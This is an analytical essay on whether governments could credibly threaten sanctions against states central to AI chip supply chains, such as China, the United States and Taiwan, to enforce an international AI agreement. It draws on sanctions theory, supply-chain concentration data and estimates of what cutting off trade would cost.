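# Sanctioning a State at the Center of AI Supply Chains

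## The AI supply chain and the case against sanctioning its main suppliers

A sanction is an economic restriction that one or more states impose on another state, the target, to punish it or change its conduct. It may be a ban on exports or imports, a freeze on assets held abroad, or a refusal of visas. Any restriction the target imposes in reply is a counter-sanction. Governments have used sanctions for decades against states that pursue nuclear weapons, and several groups that have drafted international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would use them in the same way.

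North Korea, one of the nuclear cases, sold almost nothing that the rest of the world needed, whereas China, the United States, Taiwan and a few others supply the chips, machines, minerals and computing services that everyone's AI depends on. A central state is one that supplies something AI development needs and that others cannot replace within a year or two. A peripheral state takes part in AI development but depends on inputs from central states and supplies none that they need. Cutting off a peripheral state does the others little harm, but if a central state breaks an agreement, the governments that ought to punish it also depend on what it supplies.

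### What an agreement might forbid

No such agreement is in force. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that international proposals to control computing power were still conceptual or in early negotiation. Domestic law has gone further. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and the count of arithmetic operations this takes ("compute") is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. Regulators favor compute as a measure because big training runs need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide.

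The most detailed draft of a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California that regards AI far smarter than people as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a ban on every training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would forbid research into better training methods and faster AI chips.

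*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists some milder possible rules: regular tests for dangerous abilities, public disclosure of large models, limits on military models, or a halt to a particular model while its risks remain unmanageable.

A violation might be secret or open. A government could hide a data center, divert new chips before inspectors register them, or understate the size of a training run. It could also announce that it will train what it likes, or turn the inspectors away, which other parties could take as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear matters. Baker and colleagues separate detecting a violation from penalizing it. The distinction is useful because even with perfect detection, the other parties would still have to decide how to respond.

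### Who could impose the sanctions

The United Nations Security Council is the obvious body to order sanctions, because it can oblige all UN members to impose them and has done so against Iran and North Korea. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors report a breach and the Security Council may then act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on this arrangement and suggests trade restrictions, among other penalties, for anyone who exceeds agreed compute limits.

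Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto sanctions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions, which fall under a different chapter. China and the United States can therefore each veto sanctions against themselves or a partner, so the United States could shield Taiwan. Sanctions against China or the United States must come from a coalition of governments that act on their own authority and can stop when they choose.

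Under the institute's draft, a party that suspects another of a violation notifies that party, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of the agreement's technical body at the same time. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection of the suspected site, which the host must open within 24 hours of the Council's call. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" (cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware).

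A leading party could block action against itself in the Executive Council. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. Even if a finding of guilt did not count as proactive, challenge inspections expressly require consensus, so the accused could stop the inquiry before the Council had much evidence to judge. An inspection that both members approve still needs inspectors whom the inspected state accepts. The articles on the Council, inspections, disputes and Protective Actions do not require an accused member to step aside. Scher and colleagues add that the Council's recommendations could go on to the Security Council, where both states have vetoes.

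Neither member can stop other parties from acting alone, however. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a violation to take Protective Actions, though except in emergencies that party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes or an appeal to the Security Council. France or Japan could therefore sanction the United States or China without anyone's permission, but the draft's protection against retaliation may not cover them. The parties promise not to answer Protective Actions with reprisals or sanctions, but the draft treats economic sanctions as a step before Protective Actions, not as one of them. Read literally, the promise protects a state that bombs a data center but not one that only stops buying from the violator.

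Scher and colleagues designed all this with other violators in mind. They expect that the United States and China, acting together, could bring nearly every other state into the agreement or suppress its AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) expresses a similar hope that each could bring its allies along, because the two countries are the main developers of AI and the dominant powers. This is plausible when the violator is a third country, but if it is the United States or China, one of the two main enforcers would be opposing enforcement.

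### Who supplies what

An AI chip passes through several countries before it is used. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces its route from specification to data center. Companies such as Nvidia design the chip with specialized software but don't manufacture it. A contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), prints the circuits on silicon wafers. For leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced processes, it needs lithography machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. The finished chips go into servers in data centers, where developers train and run frontier models, the most capable models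 of their time. Refined minerals such as gallium and the rare earths are used in the chips, the power supply and the cooling.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the widest survey of who dominates each stage of the AI supply chain, with data as of July 2026. Evertiq (2025), a trade publication, gives shares of chip design by country. For memory, 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, and Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, report newer figures from the research firm Counterpoint.

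| Stage | Dominant state | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | 51% of all chip design; 68% of design software and reusable designs | Evertiq |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | 92% of leading-edge logic chips (estimate from 2021) | Akimitsu |
| Memory | South Korea | 83% of high-bandwidth memory revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 박 |
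| Mineral refining | China | 99% of primary gallium (2025); 90% of rare-earth processing (2024) | Akimitsu |
| Data centers | United States | 63% of cloud revenue, three American companies (2025) | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models | China, United States | 48% and 41% of models released in 2025 | Akimitsu |

Some of these entries are more reliable than others. The figure for Taiwan is old. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a newer figure, but it is for TSMC alone rather than all of Taiwan, and it covers the whole contract chipmaking market, including older kinds of chip. TSMC's lead is still large. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) lists Samsung second with 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4. The entry for data centers uses cloud revenue as a proxy for computing capacity and assigns it to the owner's country, although many of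 the buildings are in other countries. The last row counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models among 164 releases. It gives a minor release the same weight as the best model of the year, so it is a poor guide to which country leads.

No state dominates the whole chain. The United States leads in design and cloud services but has only a tenth of the world's wafer fabrication, according to Evertiq. China leads in refining but depends on other countries for lithography. Most countries are not in the table, and the Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats their dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable.

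### Market share and chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with few suppliers, high barriers to entry and no ready way around it. People often mistake a large market share, which is easier to measure, for a chokepoint. For example, China makes 87 percent of the world's silicon metal, on Akimitsu's figures, but chips need extremely pure silicon, and China depends on other countries for much of the purification. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon for China.

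Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares the market share *s* of each participant *i* and adds up the squares:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud services score 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 (TSMC does about 90 percent of it), gallium 9,804 and extreme-ultraviolet lithography 10,000. For sanctions, the country matters more than the firm. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of high-bandwidth memory revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent. Counted separately, the three firms score about 3,900. But SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so a single decision by the South Korean government could cut off most of the supply.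 Counting them as one supplier raises the score to about 7,200.

The index measures only share, so it indicates a chokepoint only where buyers have no substitute. Akimitsu argues that this holds for packaging, lithography, high-bandwidth memory and gallium. He also shows why the price of such an input can be a misleading guide to its importance. A one percent rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by one percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so buyers would hardly be affected if its price rose tenfold, but the chips that need it could not be made without it. A memory shortage can also stop production, and higher memory prices can raise costs substantially. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four leading American chip designers spent on components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing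 the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI's data also show that the main bottleneck in the chain shifts. In late 2024 it was packaging, where the same four designers took nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity, the shortage eased, and memory became the bottleneck. In May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. TSMC also dominates leading-edge wafers, but these were less of a problem because AI chips used only about 11 percent of them and the designers could outbid phone makers. Outbidding would not help in an embargo, which would stop the phone makers' wafers too.

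### The case against sanctions

A threat is credible if the target expects the threatener to carry it out because carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. A rough sum makes the condition plain. Let *B* be what the sanctioning states gain if the target gives way, *p* the probability that sanctions make it do so, *C* the trade they give up, and *R* the damage that counter-sanctions do to them. Once the violation has happened, sanctions pay only if

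$$pB > C + R$$

The target can make the same calculation, and if the costs of sanctions exceed the benefits, the threat is a bluff. The calculation omits whatever a state gains in later disputes by having kept its word. High costs alone don't rule out sanctions, because the benefit, *B*, may be enormous. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders who feared AI enough to restrain their own developers would probably fear it enough to enforce the rules on others. The case against sanctioning a central state therefore needs more than high costs, and it has four premises.

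1. **Sanctions cost the sanctioning states too much.** By definition they cannot replace what a central state supplies within a year or two. If they stopped trading with Taiwan, they would lose most of their own supply of leading-edge chips. This makes *C* large.

2. **The target retaliates.** A central state has something to withhold, and it can choose the input that hurts most. In 2023 China began to require licenses for exports of two metals used in chips, gallium and germanium, and the next year it barred shipments of both to the United States. Gallium then became much more expensive for buyers elsewhere, as Akimitsu notes. This makes *R* large.

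3. **The coalition splits.** The losses fall unevenly, and each government would rather that the others bore them. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion worth of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, shortly before American export controls closed that market. The target can offer such a seller its business back. If an accused power has also blocked any official finding against it, a reluctant government has a respectable excuse to accept. Each defection lowers *p* and leaves more of the burden to those who stay.

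4. **The target outlasts the pressure.** It can find other suppliers or build its own industry. Liu cites Japan's restriction of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, after which South Korea fostered domestic producers. AI makes the timing worse. A frontier training run takes months, and the chips that a state already owns go on working after the deliveries stop, so the forbidden model may exist long before the shortage bites. This too lowers *p*.

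Anyone who accepts all four will conclude that *p* is small, that *C* and *R* are large, and that no state would carry out a threat to sanction a central state. Such threats are therefore not credible, and China or the United States could break an AI agreement it had signed and expect little worse than a protest.

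## When a costly threat is believed: the sanctions paradox

High costs alone do not keep states from threatening sanctions against countries whose trade matters to them. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, collected 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions on another. The United States was the most frequent target, with 103 cases, followed by Japan, South Korea, China and the European Union. But nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, and in many of those the threatener may have wanted little more than a lower tariff, so the list does not show that any state would pay heavily to enforce an AI agreement.

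### Why states sanction their adversaries

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1999) argues that whether a state will accept the cost depends on conflict expectations, or how often two states expect to be in dispute with each other.

Drezner uses the term deadlock for a dispute in which sanctions are in force and the target has not given way. Both sides lose trade for as long as it lasts. If they never expected to quarrel again, each would weigh only its losses against the issue at stake. But a concession can also affect the next dispute. The target may have given up something that would have helped it later, such as a weapon or territory, and it has shown that it yields under pressure. Adversaries have to consider these later effects, which states that seldom quarrel can ignore.

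A state considering sanctions accepts deadlock more readily when it expects more conflict with the target, because the target's losses weaken a rival and standing firm protects the state's own reputation. It may therefore impose sanctions even if it loses almost as much as the target does. It has no such reason to want an ally poorer, so it threatens an ally only if its own costs are small and the ally's are large.

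Expecting future disputes also makes the target more stubborn. If it gives in to an adversary, it loses what the adversary demanded and hands over an advantage for the next dispute, so it will endure considerable damage before conceding. An ally worries less about the next dispute and mainly compares what it would lose by conceding with the damage from sanctions. The sanctions paradox is that states sanction adversaries most readily, even though adversaries concede least.

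Drezner bases his predictions on the states' expectations of future conflict and on how much more the target would lose than the sanctioning state.

| | Few future conflicts expected (allies) | Many future conflicts expected (adversaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only slightly more | No attempt at sanctions | Minor concessions |

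Sanctions against a central state usually belong in the bottom row, because the sanctioning states would lose heavily too. On this theory, the United States and China would be quick to sanction each other over an AI agreement but would win only minor concessions, and halting a frontier training program is a major one. The theory also predicts that the United States would not even threaten Taiwan or the Netherlands.

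### How well the theory fits the record

Drezner begins with two cases in which much lighter economic pressure on a friend achieved more than severe sanctions on an adversary. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half of its prewar national product. All of Iraq's major trading partners cooperated, yet it would not give up Kuwait, and an American-led coalition took Kuwait back by force. A year later the United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and lost the next election, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

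Two cases are not enough to establish a theory, but Drezner has broader evidence. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) reports statistical tests that strongly supported the theory. His book adds a study of Russia's dealings with the other 14 former Soviet republics in the 1990s. This was close to a natural experiment, because Russia made similar demands of all of them and had economic leverage over them. Russia coerced its adversaries more often, and at greater cost to itself, but its allies conceded far more. The states that made significant concessions were exactly those that expected little conflict with Russia and faced no military threat from it.

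The pattern weakened in the next decade. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the theory to Russia's sanctions in the 2000s and found that it predicted less accurately. The sanctions had also become considerably less effective. Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's early successes had taught its neighbors to buy and sell elsewhere.

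*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) reports a more damaging result, that neither alliance nor rivalry had a systematic effect on whether sanctions succeeded. Earlier studies had disagreed about allies: some found them more likely to concede, some found no difference, and two found them less likely to concede to American sanctions. Because such results often depend on which other factors a researcher includes, Bapat and colleagues ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors that scholars had linked to success, 262,143 in all, on cases from 1971 to 2000. Heavy costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution did reliably help. A permanent member of the Security Council can keep its opponents from using the most powerful institution, though they might still work through another, such as the European Union.

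The test is not quite fair to Drezner, because he predicts how much a target concedes for a given gap in costs, and Bapat and colleagues recorded only whether it conceded or settled. They also did not examine how the factors interact. Still, his claims about costs are better supported than his claims about friends and enemies. Drezner himself acknowledges that he treats conflict expectations as fixed before the dispute begins, although sanctions may create them. A government that sanctioned an ally over AI might therefore lose that ally.

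### Threats that work leave no sanctions behind

Scholars who judged sanctions by the famous cases mostly concluded that sanctions fail. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that these scholars were studying the wrong cases. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start, so the sanctions that governments impose fall mainly on targets that heard the threat and decided to take the damage. Because of this selection effect, the cases that researchers can see are harder than the average case.

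If Drezner is right, most successes should come at the threat stage. His data on economic and regulatory disputes strongly supported this, but the larger collection by Morgan and colleagues gives a more even split. In 576 cases the target conceded or negotiated a settlement, and in 262 of them (45 percent) it did so before any sanctions began. But the collection includes sanctions for which they found no record of a prior threat. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, left those out and did not count negotiated settlements as successes. Of the 625 threats that remained, 134 worked (21 percent). Of the 491 that failed, the threatening states carried out 285 (58 percent), and 93 of those sanctions worked (33 percent). By this count, 59 percent of the successes came from threats alone.

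A model that Morgan built with Anne Miers in 1999, and that Morgan and Kobayashi tested, offers an explanation for why imposed sanctions worked more often than threats even if they were the harder cases. In the model, weak targets concede once sanctions begin, tough targets never concede, and the sanctioning state cannot tell which kind it faces. If it always backed down, weak targets would never concede. If it always carried out its threats, weak targets would concede as soon as they were threatened, and it would sanction only tough targets, which won't concede anyway. So it carries out some threats and drops others, and some weak targets hold out in the hope that it will mistake them for tough ones. Those that are sanctioned anyway concede soon afterward. Imposed sanctions never work more than half the time in this model, but imposing them occasionally makes the other threats believable.

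The model also predicts that a sanctioning state will carry out its most damaging threats least often, because a target that holds out against a ruinous threat is probably tough. Morgan and Kobayashi found the reverse, and most of the model's other predictions about how each side reacts to the other's costs and stakes also failed. They found that threats worked less often when they would cost the sanctioning state a lot, as the model predicts, but this result lost statistical significance once they controlled for other factors.

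They suspect that the model describes the costs incorrectly. Governments impose sanctions, but companies have to adjust to them by finding new customers or suppliers, or by closing. The damage may then be closer to a one-time loss than a continuing one, and a target whose companies have already adjusted gains little by giving in. On this account, sanctions hurt the target less than the value of the lost trade suggests. Companies in the sanctioning states adjust too, but they cannot do so quickly if the target is central to the supply chain.

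Morgan and colleagues count a law that promises sanctions for some offense only against countries that commit the offense, so their data also omit the states that such a law deters. An AI agreement with a sanctions clause would be a standing threat of the same kind, and its successes would be very hard to count. Researchers can try to simulate them. *How sanctions imposed by third countries could prevent war* (HEC Lausanne, 2026) describes a computer model which suggests that a threat of sanctions in the event of an invasion might have averted the war in Ukraine, but no one can check that result against events.

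### Two conditions for a successful threat

The inequality *pB* > *C* + *R* needs one more term, *A*, for what a state would lose by backing down, such as its reputation in later disputes or its standing with its own voters. With *V*, the value of stopping the violation, in place of the looser *B*, the state carries out its threat if

$$pV + A \ge C + R$$

Here *p*, *C* and *R* still stand for the chance of success, lost trade and retaliation. The target has to decide earlier, when it has only the threat to go on. It complies if

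$$qD \ge G$$

where *q* is its belief that the threat is real, expressed as a probability, *D* is the damage that sanctions would do to it, and *G* is its gain from the violation.

Drezner's argument fits these terms. *A* is large between adversaries because the sanctioning state expects to make more threats and wants the target to take them seriously. But *G* is large too, because a target that violates the agreement and holds firm also avoids giving its adversary an advantage in the next dispute.

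Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how much depends on *V*. Suppose that sanctions on a central state would cost the sanctioning state 2 percent of its annual GDP in lost trade and another 1 percent through retaliation. (What a break with China or Taiwan would really cost is a matter for economic estimates.) Backing down would cost it 0.3 percent, and the sanctions have one chance in five of working. Then

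$$0.2V + 0.3 \ge 2 + 1, \quad \text{so} \quad V \ge 13.5$$

Stopping the violation must be worth at least 13.5 percent of a year's GDP. Few foreign policy goals are worth that much to a government. The minimum *V* depends heavily on *p*, falling to 5.4 percent with an even chance of success and rising to 54 percent with one chance in twenty.

Now suppose the target is a small peripheral state, so *C* is 0.02 percent and *R* is 0.01 percent. Backing down still costs the sanctioning state 0.3 percent, ten times as much as going ahead, so it will carry out its threat even if it expects the sanctions to achieve nothing. Cutting off foreign aid even saves the donor money, and *Using the Carrot as the Stick* argues that donors are better placed to threaten the countries they support. A long record of sanctions against small states is therefore poor evidence that anyone would sanction a large one.

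Treaty drafters might try to raise *A* by making sanctions automatic, but American law is a discouraging precedent. Congress has passed many laws that require sanctions over matters such as drug trafficking and nuclear proliferation, but Drezner points out that almost all of them let the president waive the sanctions in the national interest. Most also let the executive branch decide whether a country has offended, so a government can back down with little penalty by declaring the offender innocent. The Clinton administration certified Mexico as a responsible partner in drug control and refused to certify Colombia, though Drezner finds that their records were much alike.

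Suppose that sanctions would cost the target 6 percent of GDP and that the violation is worth 3 percent. The target complies if it thinks the threat is at least 50 percent likely to be real. If the violation is worth 7 percent, it will not comply even if it is certain that sanctions will follow. The size of the gain also affects the other condition. Once sanctions have begun, the target knows the threat was real, and it gives way only if the damage exceeds the gain. *p* is therefore roughly the sanctioning state's estimate of the chance that *D* is larger than *G*, and anything that raises *G* lowers *p*.

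### Catastrophic risk and decisive advantage

Advanced AI may change both conditions, with opposite effects on whether a threat works. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that countries racing to build AI far more capable than people could lose control of it and so endanger human survival. They also discuss the belief that the first country to build it could dominate all the others. The danger raises *V*, which makes even costly threats credible, but the prospect of dominance raises *G*, which gives the target a reason to ignore them.

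A small increase in danger is enough to change the result for *V*. Suppose, again for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost a country ten years of output, or 1,000 percent of annual GDP. *V* then reaches 13.5 percent if the violation raises the probability of catastrophe by 1.35 percentage points and successful sanctions would remove that extra risk. Someone who takes the danger seriously might well estimate a larger increase in probability.

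The best objection is that nobody can measure this probability, and governments act on what they believe. A government that put the added risk at a tenth of a percentage point would value stopping the violation at 1 percent of GDP and would tolerate it. Many leaders talk about AI as a contest to win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Governments that had signed an agreement would presumably be more afraid of the risk than these leaders, but signing is much easier than enduring a trade war, and the target might doubt that they were afraid enough to endure one.

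Past cases also do not settle whether high stakes make a threat more believable. Bapat and colleagues found that threats over important issues, including weapons proliferation and human rights, succeeded more often. Morgan and Kobayashi used a narrower list of military and territorial issues and found that threats over those issues succeeded less often.

As for *G*, no sanctions its rivals could devise would deter a government that expected to dominate the world. Governments have resisted sanctions with much less at stake. Drezner's *How not to sanction* examines the UN sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the sanctions that the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. Both did crippling damage but won no observable concession.

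But *G* is an expected gain, and dominance is far from certain. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal the technology before any lead matters much. The strongest objection is that if the target loses control of the AI it has built, it gains nothing and suffers along with everyone else. The same risk that raises *V* for the sanctioning states should therefore lower *G* for the target.

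That works only if the target believes in the risk. A government that believes in the prize and dismisses the danger is the most likely to violate the agreement and the hardest to persuade afterward. Because of the selection effect, the sanctioning states would probably face this kind of government once their threat had failed, and *p* would then be very low. If *p* were 1 percent and the other figures were unchanged, *V* would have to be 270 percent of GDP. On the same assumptions about the cost of a catastrophe, the violation would have to raise the probability of one by 27 percentage points.

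## What cutting off trade with China or Taiwan would cost

Estimates of what the United States would lose if trade with China or Taiwan broke down run from 0.2 to 11 percent of a year's output. Much of that range exists because the estimates describe different things. The largest figures are for a war or the loss of all Taiwan's chips, and the smallest are for a round of tariffs. Some widely quoted numbers do not measure lost output. To enforce an AI agreement, governments would instead need to know what it costs to break off trade with a central state in peacetime.

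### War and blockade

Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of GDP. China would lose 11 percent of its GDP and the United States 6.6 percent. The loss has three channels:

- **Chips.** Without Taiwan, the world would have 62 percent less capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent less for older kinds. (The 62 percent comes from 2024 data and is well below the 92 percent that people often quote from 2021.) Bloomberg also assumes that China stops exporting its own chips and that shipping trouble makes the shortage worse. Outside China, production of advanced electronics then falls by 75 percent, and production in other industries that use chips, such as cars, falls by 65 percent.
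- **Trade.** The United States and China stop trading altogether. American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, which stand in for sanctions of every kind, and China replies in proportion. Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose capacity.
- **Financial markets.** Volatility jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Subtracting the other costs from Bloomberg's total does not give the cost of the sanctions, because Bloomberg counts only the larger of two losses for each industry, the one from missing chips or the one from lost exports. If a chip shortage cuts a car industry's output by 65 percent, a smaller loss of export orders adds nothing to the total.

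Bloomberg's blockade scenario is more useful here because most of the losses come from missing chips, so it gives a rough idea of what would happen if a coalition refused to buy from Taiwan. In the scenario, China seals off Taiwan for a year without invading, the United States and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods, and American allies impose 25 percent tariffs. World GDP falls by 5.3 percent, China's by 8.9 percent and America's by 3.2 percent. An embargo could cost less, since it need not involve tariffs on China or a military scare, and the coalition could lift it at any time. But the coalition's members would bear the chip shortage themselves while other states went on buying.

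The Bloomberg scenario closest to milder sanctions on China is one in which tensions rise but Taiwan's factories keep exporting. In this scenario, the United States and China put 25 percent tariffs on each other's goods, and American allies impose 5 percent tariffs. China loses 0.6 percent of GDP, and the United States and the world each lose 0.2 percent.

A confidential study commissioned in 2022 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, estimated that the loss of Taiwan would cut American output by 11 percent, more than three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade. The New York Times reported on the study in 2026.

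### How much depends on substitution

A "golden screw" is supply-chain experts' term for a part whose absence stops production. Bloomberg treats chips this way in the war and blockade scenarios, assuming that an industry that gets 30 percent fewer chips makes 30 percent less. A different assumption can change the result a hundredfold.

Suppose chips are 1 percent of the cost of a car and the supply of chips falls by 30 percent. If carmakers can easily use something else, they lose roughly what the missing chips were worth, which is 30 percent of 1 percent, or 0.3 percent of output. If every car needs a fixed number of chips, they build 30 percent fewer cars.

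Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is high when producers can readily replace one input with another, and zero when they cannot do so at all. With a standard production function, and with every other input unchanged, output as a share of its normal level is

$$Y = \left[0.01 \times 0.7^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + 0.99\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Lost output |
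|---|---|
| Very large | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.015 | 25% |
| 0 | 30% |

The loss stays small until substitution is almost impossible, then rises steeply. Two economists who agree that chips are hard to replace could still produce damage estimates that differ by a factor of ten if one sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.1 and the other at 0.015.

For chips, the low values are plausible at first. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that companies cannot stockpile chips as easily as oil, and that a company that switches chip suppliers has to change its software and have it certified again. Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks. But a carmaker with too few chips can save them for its most profitable models or leave out features that need them, so assuming strict proportions over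 a full year probably overstates the loss from a given shortage. It could also understate the loss, because a product may need one particular Taiwanese chip that nobody else makes. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cause a worldwide loss of more than 15 percent if that were true everywhere and all chip-using industries stopped.

### A full break with China

*What if?* (2023), by Baqaee, Hinz and other economists from the Kiel Institute and several universities, examines a break in trade without a war. In its scenario, the G7 (seven rich democracies, including the United States, Germany and Japan) and their allies stop all trade with China and Russia, while both sides keep trading with neutral countries. The paper focuses on Germany, which bought goods and services from China worth about 2.3 percent of its national expenditure in 2019. National expenditure is everything households, the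 government and investors spend. Baqaee and colleagues prefer it to GDP because it falls when imports become more expensive, while GDP may not.

Germany would lose about 5 percent of its national expenditure in the first few months, 3 to 4 percent over the first year, and a little under 2 percent after three years. In the long run the loss would settle at about 1.5 percent a year. (The simulation itself gives 1.26 percent. Lower investment, which it leaves out, could raise that to 1.9.)

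The loss shrinks over time because buyers find other suppliers. Baqaee and colleagues represent this with a trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade between countries responds to a change in its cost. They set it at 0.5 for the first months, 1.5 for a year and 4 for the long run. The one-year value comes from the response to President Trump's first round of tariffs. They chose a cautious value for the first months, and lowering it further to 0.1 raised the loss only to about 6 percent.

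A loss of 5 percent would be close to the 5.7 percent that the German economy shrank in the 2009 financial crisis. The loss could be larger, because people who lose income also spend less at home. During the 2022 energy crisis, models that included this effect estimated losses about 30 percent larger, and the same adjustment here would raise 5 percent to 6.5 percent. Baqaee and colleagues call the costs severe but manageable. Giving up all trade would cost far more, nearly 32 percent of German expenditure even in the long run.

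Most of the initial loss comes from the suddenness of the break. If the West withdrew over three years, it would avoid the deep early fall but end with the same permanent loss. Such a slow withdrawal would be little help against a government that had begun a forbidden training run, which takes months. States that want a cheaper threat would therefore have to reduce their dependence before anyone violates the agreement. The consultancy EY-Parthenon estimates that ending reliance on China would cost the United States, the eurozone and Britain $23.6 trillion over 25 years, according to The Next Web's *Decoupling from China would cost the West $23.6tn*. The American share is nearly $14 trillion, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Trump has tried to decouple from China*. Spread evenly, the total is about $0.9 trillion a year, a little under 2 percent of the three economies' combined output. Complete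 independence is therefore an expensive way to prepare for a sanction that may never be necessary, and it would be more sensible for a government to begin with the few inputs it could not replace in a crisis.

In *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, European Central Bank (ECB) staff economists Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier got much larger losses from the same underlying model. They simulated an end to all trade in parts and materials between an American-led West and a Chinese-led East, assigning countries to sides by their votes at the United Nations. The world would lose about 2 percent of its expenditure in the long run and roughly five times as much in the short run. These losses are probably larger than in the German result because every country has to join one side, leaving no neutral ones to trade with both, and because wages do not adjust in the short run. If the split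 covered only strategically important industries, the loss would be 0.7 percent in the long run and 2.9 percent in the short run.

The newest estimate is for a break between the United States and China alone. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses a table of trade among 50 industries in 80 economies and assumes that companies would fail to replace 30 percent of the business they lost. It estimates that the United States would lose 0.6 percent of its economic activity and China 1.4 percent. These figures are not shares of GDP, because they measure gross activity, which counts a part again each time it is sold inside another product. They are much lower than the ECB figures, partly because both countries would keep trading with everyone else.

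### The missing minerals

Bloomberg's war estimate leaves out the critical minerals and magnets that China would almost certainly stop exporting. Baqaee and colleagues warn that their industry categories are too broad to show what happens when Germany runs short of gallium or rare earths. Both estimates are therefore likely to be too low.

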